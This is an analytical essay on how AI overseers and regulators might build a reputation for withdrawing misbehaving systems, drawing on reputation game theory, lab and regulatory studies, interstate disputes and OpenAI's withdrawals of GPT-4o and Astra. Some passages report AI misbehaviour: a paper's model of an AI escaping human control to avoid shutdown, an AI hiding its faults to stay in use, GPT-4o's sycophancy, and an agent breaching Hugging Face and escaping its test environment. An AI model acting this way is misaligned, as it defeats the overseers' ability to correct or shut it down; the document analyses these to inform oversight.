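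Suppose the dispute in the first row concerns a relationship that will last ten years. If a fight begins, there is an even chance that it lasts more than about three years and eight months, and a 3% chance that it is still going after nine years. In fights that last that long, both sides are as tough as they claimed. The model counts only the two parties' losses, so it leaves out the harm to users who lose their system during the fight.

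Dependence on AI shifts the balance towards the developer. In the general formula, a regulator with reputation *p* is evenly matched with a developer whose reputation is *p* raised to the power *b* / ((1 − *b*)*a*). If the regulator gains ten times as much from compliance as it loses from fighting, then with a reputation of 0.10 it is evenly matched with a developer whose reputation is 0.79. If it gains only 1.1 times as much, it is evenly matched with a developer whose reputation is 0.12.

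A long fight requires both sides to have a reputation worth defending. Kreps and Wilson contrast this with a series of identical challengers that each play once. In that case, the first challenger nearly always complies unless it really is stubborn, because it has no later rounds in which to benefit from a bluff. A regulator is therefore much less likely to get into a long fight with a small firm that has one product than with a company that expects to release a new model every few months.

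A regulator can shorten the fight by limiting how long a dispute stays open, for example with permits that expire. In the continuous-time game, halving the length of the relationship halves the duration of the fight and the losses from it without changing either side's chance of winning. A stronger initial reputation also helps by making the developer more likely to give in before the fight begins.

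### Doing the wrong thing to look good

An overseer may withdraw a system it knows is harmless to protect its own reputation. Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, construct a model in which this kind of concern destroys all the value of a relationship, even though the person protecting their reputation is honest.

*Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky 2024) explains the model, which is about a car mechanic. Each customer's car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants to make the right repair, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later customers see which repairs the mechanic made but not whether the cars needed them.

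Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the customer, the wrong one is worth −2, and there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is bad. If customers expect an honest mechanic to make the right repair, each new engine doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad, and eight in a row would drive customers away. After seven in a row, an honest mechanic whose next car needs an engine gets 1 now and nothing afterwards by replacing it. A tune-up gives the mechanic −2 now but proves that the mechanic isn't bad, which is worth 1 in every later period. If the discount factor is above 0.75, the mechanic does the useless tune-up.

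The eighth customer foresees this and goes elsewhere. A seventh engine replacement in a row would then end the business, so the mechanic avoids that one too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, back to the first. As a result, nobody ever hires the mechanic, provided that customers would always return to one who had proved honest.

The distortion applies quite directly to AI. Suppose hospitals rely on an overseer to identify dangerous systems and worry that it might be too lax to withdraw any. An honest overseer that has found several systems in a row to be safe begins to look lax, and it may withdraw a harmless one to prove otherwise. If hospitals instead worry that the overseer withdraws everything, an honest one that has just removed several dangerous systems may leave the next dangerous one online.

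The complete collapse is less likely to carry over. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) identifies a class of games that produce it, in which the audience can opt out, opting out is the worst outcome for the player with the reputation, and every action that would attract the audience carries some risk of looking bad. Hospitals can opt out by not adopting AI, but a challenger in the chain-store game opts out by complying, which is what the overseer wants. So the result is a warning about how an overseer treats the people it serves. It doesn't show that a tough reputation would fail to deter challengers.

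The overseer can also reduce the problem. Ely and colleagues show that if the audience sees exactly what the expert did and how the decision depended on the facts, there are typically equilibria in which a patient expert does about as well as if nobody had doubted its honesty. Publishing the test results behind each withdrawal would bring an overseer closer to this situation, though in their mechanic example, information about whether past repairs worked doesn't remove the problem unless it is perfectly accurate. A costly gift from the mechanic to customers can help if it is large enough to attract them by itself and a bad mechanic would never make it. Similarly, an overseer might compensate the users of a system it withdraws.

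A binding rule may be more practical. In the example where a right repair is worth 1 to the customer and a wrong one is worth -2, customers are always willing to hire if they think there is more than a one-in-three chance that something forces the mechanic to make the right repair. Ely and Välimäki also show that all parties can avoid the losses if they all have long-run objectives. A hospital chain that works with the same overseer for years could be patient after a run of suspicious decisions, whereas a one-time customer has no reason to be.

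### Reputations that wear off

A reputation can fade even if the overseer does nothing dramatic. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that a player whose actions others see only imperfectly can't permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that isn't credible. The result applies well to AI, where outsiders usually notice when a popular system disappears but may never hear about a defection that the overseer tolerated.

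A small lapse does little damage to a very good reputation. For example, suppose observers see signs of punishment in 90% of cases when the overseer punishes a defection and in 30% when it doesn't. They expect an irresolute overseer to punish half of all defections. If the overseer's reputation is 0.50, a single case with no sign of punishment reduces it to 0.20. If its reputation is 0.99, the same case reduces it only to 0.96, because observers mostly attribute the missing sign to bad information.

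An irresolute overseer with an excellent reputation is therefore tempted to let a defection pass now and then. But in this example, these lapses typically reduce its reputation from 0.99 to around 0.5 after about 15 defections. Cripps and colleagues point out that a reputation can last permanently when observers see every action, because the first lapse would expose the overseer, so it doesn't risk one. A public register of reported defections and the overseer's response to each would bring an AI overseer closer to that case.

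The result concerns the very long run, and a patient player can still benefit from its reputation in the meantime. This may be enough for an overseer that needs to deter defections for only ten years.

Observers may also learn about the overseer from other sources, such as leaked emails or budget documents. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (2026) adds such public information to the chain-store game and finds that even a very long series of potential entrants produces full deterrence only if the cost of fighting is below a certain threshold. If this carries over to AI, adding more future systems won't restore full deterrence once the overseer loses too much from each withdrawal.

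As noted earlier, changes of leadership can keep a reputation from fading, but their frequency matters. Wolitzky covers a model of a firm whose competence observers infer from the quality of its products. If management never changes, a good record eventually becomes so secure that the firm can safely slack off, which undermines its incentive to make an effort from the start. If management changes in every period, observers can't learn anything about the current managers from past quality, so the managers have no reason to make an effort either. Between these extremes, there is an equilibrium in which competent managers always make an effort, as long as effort is not too burdensome. A regulator that got a new head before every major decision would have almost no reputation, but an occasional change could keep its officials careful.

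As noted earlier, a patient player can keep its reputation even when observers have short memories. In Pei's model, this is because a player that loses a good reputation never finds it worthwhile to rebuild it, so its recent record stops being clean at most once. An observer who sees a clean record can therefore be almost sure that the player's next action will also be tough.

Longer memories among observers can even make an overseer less reliable. Suppose observers remember the last 20 cases and know that the overseer tolerated one defection, but not when. If they believe it tolerates every 20th defection, they expect about a 95% chance of punishment and still comply. The overseer can then let one defection in 20 pass without losing compliance, which confirms the belief. If observers remember only two cases and the overseer tolerated one, they put the chance of tolerance at 50%, and a challenger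 is much more likely to test the overseer.

Pei's result assumes that toughness is less harmful to the player when the other side cooperates, which is true of withdrawals. It also assumes that observers can see in every period whether the player was tough, even when there was no challenge. An overseer would therefore need to do something visible in periods without a challenge, such as keeping a fallback ready.

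### Provoking the challenger

Deterrence depends on how much worse the overseer treats systems that defect than systems that comply. In the chain-store payoffs, withdrawal lowers a defecting system's payoff by 1. Suppose it lowers a compliant system's payoff by the same amount. If the overseer withdraws defecting systems with probability *q* and compliant ones with probability *r*, a system complies only if *q* − *r* is greater than *b*, its gain from defecting without being withdrawn.

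With *b* = ½, an overseer that withdraws 70% of defecting systems and no compliant ones deters defection. If it then starts withdrawing systems on weak evidence to look tougher, it might remove 90% of defecting systems but also 45% of compliant ones. The difference between the two rates falls from 70 to 45 percentage points, which makes defecting the better choice. Challengers may be fully convinced that the overseer is tough and still defect, because compliance no longer protects them enough.

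*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) makes a more extreme version of this point. The paper models an AI system that earns a constant reward until humans shut it down, which they do with a fixed probability in each period. The system can give up a one-time amount of reward to escape human control for good, and the attempt always succeeds. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 0.1% chance of shutdown per period, escaping is worthwhile if the system gives up less than about 8 periods' reward. The limit rises to about 49 periods' reward at a 1% chance and about 82 at 5%.

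So a higher risk of shutdown gives this system more reason to resist. But the system faces the same risk whether it behaves well or badly, whereas a threat is supposed to make the risk depend on behavior. If complying removed the risk, the system would do better to comply even if escaping itself had no downside. With real overseers, good behavior lowers the risk without removing it, because they make mistakes and also retire well-behaved systems when something better comes along. Saklakov also assumes that escape always succeeds, and any chance of failure would make compliance more attractive.

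Saklakov also argues that peace is stable only if the system would lose by resisting. Otherwise, humans who foresee resistance will want to shut it down first. A reputation for early withdrawals could make peace less stable if a system took it as a sign that humans would shut it down before it had done anything wrong.

Threats can also change what people want to do. *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* cites a growing body of research in which formal devices for enforcing cooperation weakened people's own motivation to cooperate. If a regulator treated every mistake as an offence, an AI developer's staff might similarly do what the rules require but volunteer nothing more.

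### Driving faults out of sight

A developer that expects a withdrawal after every fault has a reason to keep faults secret. Suppose it finds a fault that the overseer doesn't know about, and it would lose 100 from a withdrawal. If it keeps quiet, there is a 30% chance that the overseer finds out and withdraws the system anyway, so its expected loss is 30.

If the overseer withdraws the system after every report, the developer loses 100 by reporting a fault, and will report it only if the overseer adds a fine of more than about 233 for concealment. If the overseer withdraws the system after only a quarter of reports and otherwise lets the developer fix the fault, the developer loses 25 on average by reporting, and will report without any fine. The harsher policy makes the overseer look tougher in the cases that come to light, but it also reduces the number of those cases.

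Concealment also distorts the record that a reputation depends on. An overseer that sees few faults may conclude that its threats are working when developers have only become better at hiding faults. An AI system could also have an incentive to hide its faults, if it can recognise them and acts as though it wants to stay in use.

If the overseer is lenient towards developers who report their own breaches, a developer could break the rules on purpose, confess to escape punishment, and keep most of the gain. The overseer can limit this by taking away the gain from a deliberate breach even if the developer reports it, and by reserving leniency for accidents, which involve no deliberate choice that punishment could deter. It then has to tell deliberate breaches from accidents, which is difficult when the developer holds most of the evidence.

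Clear rules about what the overseer punishes are the best available way to deal with both provocation and concealment. They would need to state which breaches lead to withdrawal, what evidence the overseer must have, and how a developer can get a system back. A compliant developer then knows that it is safe from punishment, and one that finds an accidental fault knows the consequences of reporting it. Precise rules do lead companies to go as close to a breach as they can, and they can't cover kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of yet. An overseer could keep some discretion for those cases and use milder measures, such as a temporary restriction, until it has written a rule.

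## Do people, firms and states learn from past toughness?

An overseer can build a reputation for resolve only if observers think it might be resolute, notice how it responds to defections and adjust their behaviour. Researchers have looked for such observers in laboratories, among polluting factories and in two centuries of disputes between states. Laboratory researchers can set the payoffs and change one thing at a time, but their participants play for a few dollars. The stakes are real in studies of factories and states, but it is harder to show that a past punishment changed how others behaved.

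### Lenders, borrowers and monopolists

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, had participants play an eight-round lending game. In each round a lender chose whether to lend, and a borrower who got a loan chose whether to repay it or keep the money. Most borrowers earned more in any single round by keeping the money, but a few earned more by repaying, and lenders couldn't tell which kind they faced. A borrower of the first kind who repays is like an irresolute overseer who withdraws a system, because the borrower gives something up now to look like one of the few who prefer to repay.

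After many repetitions, people played roughly as the theory predicts. Borrowers whose payoffs favoured keeping the money repaid in early rounds and defaulted more often towards the end. But they repaid more often, and until later in the game, than predicted. Camerer and Weigelt show that this would be rational if lenders thought another 17% of borrowers preferred to repay, whatever their payoffs. They call this belief a "homemade" prior because participants brought it with them to the experiment. *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Cox, Jones and colleagues, 2015) describes a follow-up in which every borrower's payoffs favoured keeping the money. Behaviour still fitted the prediction for a 17% prior surprisingly well.

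In theory, an overseer cannot build a reputation unless observers allow some chance that it always punishes. The lenders seem to have allowed, without prompting, some chance that a borrower was honest. *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* (Jung, Kagel and Levin, 1994) found the same for toughness. In its experiment, a monopolist faced eight possible entrants in turn, as in the chain-store game. Weak (irresolute) monopolists often fought the early entrants, even in sessions where the experimenters had not created any strong monopolists.

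The theory is worse at predicting how behaviour will change. *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building* (Ochs and Neral, 1992) reports much the same results as Camerer and Weigelt found with the same payoffs. But when Ochs and Neral changed the borrowers' payoffs, people responded systematically in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction, and a homemade prior couldn't explain it. Jung and colleagues also rejected several of Kreps and Wilson's predictions. So the chain-store formulas are probably a fair guide to the general pattern of behaviour but a poor guide to how much a given change in payoffs would matter.

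### Challengers test the defender first

*The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) reports the most detailed results on deterrence. In this experiment at Princeton, each participant was either a challenger or a defender. Defenders earned 300 points if the challenger stayed out and 160 if they tolerated a challenge. One defender in three was resolute, with payoffs that made fighting a challenge better than tolerating it. The others earned only 70 points by fighting. Each challenger could see how the defender had responded to earlier challenges. Some sessions had four challengers per defender and others eight, and everyone played the whole series four times.

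More than 80% of first challengers in the four-challenger game went ahead, and about the same share did in the eight-challenger game. Most irresolute defenders gave way to them. In theory, about 36% should challenge in each round of the four-challenger game, as long as the defender hasn't backed down. The first three challengers in the eight-challenger game should stay out, because even an irresolute defender would be certain to fight them. Defenders fought 24 percentage points less often in the first round of the eight-challenger game than in that of the four-challenger game, although in theory they should fight more often when they have more challengers ahead.

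Deterrence emerged from about the third round. Challengers then tended to stay out if the defender had never backed down, and challenged much more often if it had. Irresolute defenders who had started fighting kept at it too long, usually until the second-to-last round. In a separate one-round version, irresolute defenders chose to fight only 8% of the time, so they weren't fighting for its own sake. People seem to have understood that future rounds were worth protecting, without paying much attention to how many were left.

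Nearly half of the defenders never tried to build a reputation. Several said afterwards that they had picked whichever option paid more in the current round. Others learned slowly, including one who described the benefits of fighting early and added, "It took a while to figure out." Even in the fourth repetition of the long game, irresolute defenders gave way to the first challenger about half the time.

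People who fought the first challenger earned less in that round and more afterwards. Their higher later earnings overstate the effect of a single early fight, because these people were also more likely to keep fighting.

These results support the idea of early withdrawals somewhat more than the theory does. In the ten-system example, the first seven systems comply because of the prior alone, so the overseer never has to act. Tingley and Walter's challengers mostly didn't assume the defender was tough, and those in the middle rounds held back after seeing it fight. An overseer of AI systems should probably expect early tests too, and its response to them may matter a great deal. But resentment may explain some of the early challenges, since a challenger that stayed out earned 95 points while the defender earned 300, and some participants complained that the game favoured defenders. The sacrifice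 was also tiny, since an irresolute defender lost 90 points, or about four and a half cents, by fighting instead of giving way.

Cox and colleagues found that a bad record can hurt a player less than the theory implies. Their participants played five repeated games in which one player chose whether to trust another, then five more with new partners who could see the second player's record. The new partners were more trusting when that record was cooperative, but no less trusting when it was uncooperative. If challengers were equally forgiving, tolerating one defection would not ruin an overseer's reputation. But Tingley and Walter's challengers were not forgiving, and their game is much closer to the overseer's problem.

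Many overseers are organisations rather than individuals. Cox and colleagues describe an experiment by Kagel and McGee in which two-person teams made each decision together and could discuss it in a private chat. The teams tried to guess when their opponents would stop cooperating and to stop one round earlier. The theory explains this behaviour as deliberate imitation of a player who always copies the opponent's previous move, but the chat logs contained no sign of such imitation.

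### What one fine did to other factories

In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied whether factories learn from how a regulator treats their neighbours. They followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills in 23 jurisdictions from 1988 to 1996. The mills broke their water pollution limits 423 times, but regulators imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000.

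In the year after a mill was fined, the probability of a violation fell by about 64% across the state. The estimates for individual states ranged from 31% to 75%. The second-year reduction was about 27%, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. An average jurisdiction had only about two violations a year to begin with, so the first-year effect would amount to one or two fewer.

To isolate the regulator's reputation, Shimshack and Ward estimated the effect of a recent fine on all mills in the jurisdiction together with any extra effect on the fined mill. They couldn't distinguish the extra effect from zero, and including it raised the total reduction only from 64% to 67%, so the other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined one.

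Shimshack and Ward also tried to rule out other causes by adjusting for lasting differences between states and between mills, national trends, the seasons and local unemployment. Regulators may inspect a mill because they already suspect a problem, so Shimshack and Ward used inspection rates at other mills to isolate the part of a mill's inspection rate unrelated to such suspicions. The mills reported their own pollution, but their reports were no worse when an inspector was present. A comparison without these adjustments gives nearly the same result, with 62% fewer violations in the years after a fine.

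The direction of the fines' effect seems believable, but its exact size is less so. Regulators impose fines after violations, so a bad spell could lead to a fine and then end by itself. Shimshack and Ward corrected for this with inspections but not with fines, partly because fines arrived more than five months after the violation on average. A new state government might also start fining mills and put pressure on them in other ways at the same time. All 24 fines came from just eight of the 23 authorities.

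Regulators also issued 44 formal orders and notices that carried no fine, and these had no detectable effect on any mill. A 10% larger fine reduced violations by only about 1% more. Mills seem to have cared mainly about whether the regulator was willing to impose any real penalty. If AI developers are similar, an overseer that only sends warnings would gain no reputation, while imposing even a modest penalty could do much to build one.

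In a later study, *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings* (2018), Shimshack and Ward examine which firms a regulator should threaten. They point out that the burden of a threat depends on how often the regulator has to carry it out. Suppose an overseer withdraws a system after every defection and loses 5 units of value each time. It loses 5 units a year to a developer that defects every year, but only 0.5 a year to one that defects every ten years. In data on American water pollution, they found that extra enforcement prevented about ten times as many violations for the same expense when regulators aimed it at infrequent violators. Frequent violators responded more to a given increase in the threat, but regulators had to punish them so often that this advantage disappeared.

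In practice, regulators concentrate on frequent violators, but an AI overseer with limited resources might do better to keep its threat believable to the developers that usually comply. However, the study assumes that firms already know how likely punishment is, so it covers how to maintain a threat but not how to establish one.

### A company that fought when fighting was cheap

The original theory was about monopolists, and historical records make it possible to check whether one monopolist behaved as the theory says. *Predation and its rate of return* (Genesove and Mullin, 2015) examined the American Sugar Refining Company between 1887 and 1914. It compared sugar prices with the cost of producing more sugar and concluded that the price wars after two major episodes of rivals entering the market were predatory, meaning that the company was trying to hurt its rivals and not just compete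 with them.

The wars strengthened the company's reputation for willingness to fight them. The clearest benefit was that it could then buy new entrants and small competitors for less. The reputation may also have discouraged others from building refineries, but the evidence for that is weaker.

American Sugar started these price wars only when they cost it little relative to what its rivals lost. This is what one would expect if a firm's willingness to fight depends on the cost, and it means competitors couldn't learn from the company's record what it would do when fighting was expensive.

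### Past acts or present interests

Governments have long acted as if their reputations were at stake. President Truman said that failing to respond in Korea "would be an open invitation to new acts of aggression elsewhere". Several political scientists have looked for evidence that other governments draw such conclusions and found little.

*Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) summarises the arguments of Jonathan Mercer, Daryl Press and Ted Hopf. Mercer, drawing on psychology, argued that leaders explain an adversary's retreat by the circumstances of that crisis, so the adversary doesn't get a reputation for weakness. In his account, they attribute unwelcome toughness to the adversary's character, so it can still get a reputation for resolve. Press studied European politics in the 1930s and American decisions during the Cold War. He found that leaders predicted an opponent's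 behaviour from its present power and what it had at stake, and he found no sign that they used its record of backing down. Hopf found that Soviet leaders inferred nothing about Europe or East Asia from American actions in less important regions.

In the AI version of Press's argument, a developer wondering whether a regulator would withdraw an AI system used in hospitals could ignore the regulator's past decisions and count the hospitals that depend on the system.

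Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that this contrast is partly false, because a government's past acts are evidence of its interests. In the AI example, the number of hospitals that depend on the system is public, but the developer doesn't know how much the regulator minds disrupting them. Past withdrawals are one way to find out. The developer may then say that "the regulator won't risk it" without mentioning that it drew this conclusion from past withdrawals.

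Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister cited British conduct from Suez in 1956 to Rhodesia as evidence that Britain would not fight over a colonial issue. After the invasion, Argentine representatives said only that Britain didn't care enough about the islands. A historian who read only the records of the crisis would conclude that reputation had played no part.

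### Why the confrontations are the wrong place to look

A reputation that works prevents confrontations, so studying only confrontations creates a selection problem. Suppose a tough reputation deters 90 of 100 developers that would otherwise break a rule, and the other ten break it because they have so much to gain. Anyone who studies those ten confrontations will find that the reputation failed every time, because the 90 successes produced no confrontations. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth note in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* that this kind of selection generally makes the damage from a bad reputation look smaller than it is. Lists of AI incidents have the same defect, since they include only cases in which nothing deterred the system or its maker.

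Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore looked at pairs of states in every year, including the years when nothing happened. Their data cover disputes from 1816 to 2001 in which a state used, displayed or threatened force. They counted a state as having backed down if it yielded without fighting, and as having stood firm if it fought and won. They left out ambiguous outcomes, such as fighting and losing. After allowing for military power, distance, alliances and the number of disputes each state had recently been in, they found:

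| What the state did a year earlier | Chance of a new challenge, compared with a state that hadn't done so in ten years |
|---|---|
| Backed down | More than twice as high |
| Backed down, counting only challenges from other states than the one it yielded to | About 60% higher |
| Backed down over territory | More than 15 times as high, for a new challenge over territory |
| Fought and won | About a third lower |

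The second row matters most for an overseer that hopes to influence developers it has never punished. States that had only watched a retreat learned from it, though less than the state that had benefited. States also seem to learn much more from similar disputes. In the third row, backing down in a dispute about something other than territory had a far smaller effect on later territorial challenges, and that effect might have been due to chance. By analogy, a developer of trading systems may learn little from the withdrawal of a companion chatbot.

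The evidence is weaker for a good reputation than for a bad one. The benefit of having fought and won appears only after adjusting for the number of disputes a state had been in. Most of the results are also open to a different form of Press's objection. Trouble at home might lead a government to back down and also attract new challengers, even if none of them considered its record. Backing down still has an effect when each pair of states is compared only with itself over time, but this comparison rules out only permanent weaknesses as the explanation, not temporary ones.

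Past toughness doesn't always help either. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite studies by Paul Huth and others in which states that had been conciliatory in an earlier crisis did worse in the next one with the same opponent, but states that had bullied the opponent often did worse too. This fits the earlier point that punishment can provoke a challenger as well as deter it.

Separatist conflicts resemble the chain-store game unusually closely, because one government may face several regions that want independence, and each region can see how the government treated the others. Tingley and Walter report Barbara Walter's finding that governments with a reputation for toughness could deter later separatists. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo likewise write in War on the Rocks that governments that concede to separatists are more likely to face further challenges than those that hold firm. But concessions might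 be more common where the state is weak and would have faced more revolts anyway.

The two sides have since moved closer together. In a reply in War on the Rocks, one critic agreed that a state's past behaviour probably influences its potential adversaries, but still rejected the claim that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. The disagreement over early AI withdrawals is similar, because the doubtful claim is usually that acting in one case will affect a different one.

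### Who owns the reputation

In Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's data, a state that had backed down was about as likely to face new challenges whether or not the leader responsible was still in power. If the reputation belonged to the leader, it would have disappeared when the leader left, and new challenges would have become less likely.

Renshon and colleagues tested this more directly with two survey experiments, one about an abstract conflict between countries A and B and the other about a detailed crisis between the United States and Iran. Respondents learned that a country had stood firm or backed down in the past, under its current leader or a previous one, and then judged how it would act now. Past behaviour under a previous leader had a large effect on their answers. The effect was about half as large again when the same leader was still in office, so a change of leader would remove roughly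 a third of the reputation. The leader mattered more when respondents believed leaders had more influence over foreign policy.

A regulator that decides by fixed procedures should therefore keep most of its reputation when its head changes, while a developer whose founder makes every important decision would probably keep less when the founder leaves. Both experiments measured opinions about imaginary situations, so they show how people reason about past behaviour but not what they would risk based on that reasoning.

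The effect of an overseer's reputation also depends on the overseer's own beliefs. In a confrontation, each side is more willing to hold out if it expects the other to give way. A developer that comes to see an overseer as tough becomes more willing to concede. If the overseer realises this, it has more reason to stand firm, and the developer can anticipate that too. *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining* (Dafoe, Zwetsloot and Cebul, 2021) estimated that beliefs about the other side's beliefs accounted for 40% to 70% of the reputation effect in its survey experiment.

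Such beliefs can also be wrong. Dafoe and colleagues recount how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's missile strength and then escalated over Berlin because he thought the Americans had believed him. He had to back down when he learned they hadn't. An overseer could make the same mistake by withdrawing a system, assuming that this had impressed developers, and then threatening a developer who wasn't impressed.

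### The closest match

The paper mills are the best available comparison for a regulator facing successive AI systems. A public agency dealt with the same companies for years, and all of them could see its penalties. The companies also had money to lose and staff who could follow what happened to others. The comparison is weaker for a developer policing its own systems, which has no neighbouring firms to deter.

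Even for a regulator, the most important difference between fining a mill and withdrawing an AI system is that the fine didn't hurt the public. A $48,000 fine used up some staff time and political goodwill, but people could still get paper, so the regulator never had to show that it would hurt the public to punish a company. States that fight do accept losses as large as those from a withdrawal, but they are often protecting something they value directly, such as territory, whereas an overseer that withdraws a useful system gives up the thing it wants to keep.

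The size of the sacrifice was also fairly stable in the laboratory and at the mills, whereas the loss from withdrawing AI systems can grow with each new system. A regulator of frontier AI oversees only a handful of large developers, so it will have far fewer chances to establish a pattern than regulators had with 217 mills. In all these studies, the observers who learned from past toughness were people or organisations run by people.

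## What have developers' own withdrawals of AI models shown?

Most of the public record of developers removing their own AI models comes from OpenAI. Between April 2025 and September 2026, the company rolled back an update, removed a popular model, restored it, retired it for good, halted some work on an unreleased model and cancelled a launch. Some of these decisions were responses to misbehaviour, and one took away something many users badly wanted to keep, but none did both.

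### The flattering update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for a long time. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made it excessively agreeable, or sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The company finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

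ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. They lost very little in the rollback, because the service kept running and they got back the version they had been using the week before. OpenAI gave up an update that had done well in a small user trial. Almost any developer would have accepted that loss to stop an embarrassing problem. If 95 of every 100 irresolute developers would have done the same, the rollback raises a reputation of 0.10 only to about 0.105.

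It is also doubtful that the flattery was a defection, because the model was doing more of what OpenAI had rewarded. During training, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* describes a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval, which sounds like a goal that a threat could work against, but because the company had rewarded the behavior, the remedy was to change the training.

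OpenAI also had a chance to stop the update before launch. Some of its expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because users in the trial liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the usual metrics looked good. Until then, it had used its tests for deception mostly to track progress.

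### Removing GPT-4o and giving it back

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT at the same time. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes release notes that tied the removal to GPT-5's launch and cited no fault in the old models. GPT-5 came with a router that chose a model for each query, so OpenAI probably wanted a simpler product.

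Many users were furious, and Willison found that the loss of GPT-4o was their biggest complaint. On 8 August, OpenAI said Plus subscribers could keep using the model and that it would watch usage before deciding how long to offer older models. Four days later its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a fuller return, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). Subscribers no longer had to change a setting to find GPT-4o, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

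This reversal isn't good evidence that OpenAI lacks resolve, because GPT-4o hadn't done anything to be punished for. Even a very resolute developer has no reason to keep a harmless product from paying customers.

But the episode did show how much trouble a removal can cause. GPT-5 was newer and available immediately, yet OpenAI gave way to many of the complaints within about a day. Suppose observers used to think a developer would lose 1 by removing a popular model, and now think it would lose 3. If, as assumed earlier, a third as many overseers will accept a loss three times as large, a developer that has shown it will accept a loss of 1 has only a one-in-three chance of going through with the removal. Its threat is now less believable, even though observers have learned nothing new about its character.

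Some kinds of misbehaviour may make a system harder to withdraw because users grow attached to them. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers needed more time to move creative work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) says that the model was known for a people-pleasing style and that some people had grown attached to it. OpenAI had removed the most extreme flattery in April, but milder forms of the same trait may have helped to bring the model back in August. A model that flatters its users, or encourages them to confide in it, gives the overseer a reason to act but also increases the number of people who will object.

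Altman's promise of notice could also make it harder to withdraw a model as punishment. The promise was presumably meant for routine retirements, and most customers would accept an exception in an emergency. But if the misbehaviour were less clear-cut, a developer that removed a model overnight would have to explain why it had broken its promise.

### Why the final retirement held

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave subscribers 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Its reasons were that the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 offered more warmth and more control over personality, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

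That percentage probably understates how many people cared, because the total presumably includes free users, who hadn't been able to choose GPT-4o since August. Even 0.1% of a service with several hundred million users is several hundred thousand people. OpenAI acknowledged that some of them would find the loss frustrating.

This time OpenAI didn't give way, but it did soften the change. According to its help page, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, when those chatbots would switch automatically to the closest newer model. Even this final retirement applied only to ChatGPT, and outside developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, the interface for building it into their own products.

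This was a routine retirement, so it is almost no evidence of resolve. OpenAI also removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than six weeks after crediting GPT-5.1 with some of the warmth that users had missed. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI removed o3 and GPT-4.5 on 28 May because few people used them.

The retirement is more useful as a demonstration of how to make a removal last. Between August and February, OpenAI copied the qualities that users valued in the old model, let most users switch on their own, and then set a retirement date for the rest. An overseer could prepare for a withdrawal in the same way, by making sure that a substitute has the qualities users are attached to, which benchmarks may not measure. However, the process took six months. OpenAI was in no hurry and might have managed it faster, but an overseer responding to a dangerous system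 probably could not wait that long.

### Slowing work on Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI held back an unreleased model, then called Astra. After testing it, the company announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines these as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them when given only a broad goal. The company paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

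OpenAI went further after one of its agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, the company rewards a model for good responses. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI said that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

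Part of this halt was a response to misbehaviour. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, links it to an unreleased model's escape from its test environment. But Astra wasn't involved in the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI restricted it because of what it might be able to do rather than anything it had done.

OpenAI's halt is better evidence about published triggers. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, required the company to slow down until it had the right safeguards. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government. Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to stop training in February, but OpenAI kept to its framework, at least for a few weeks.

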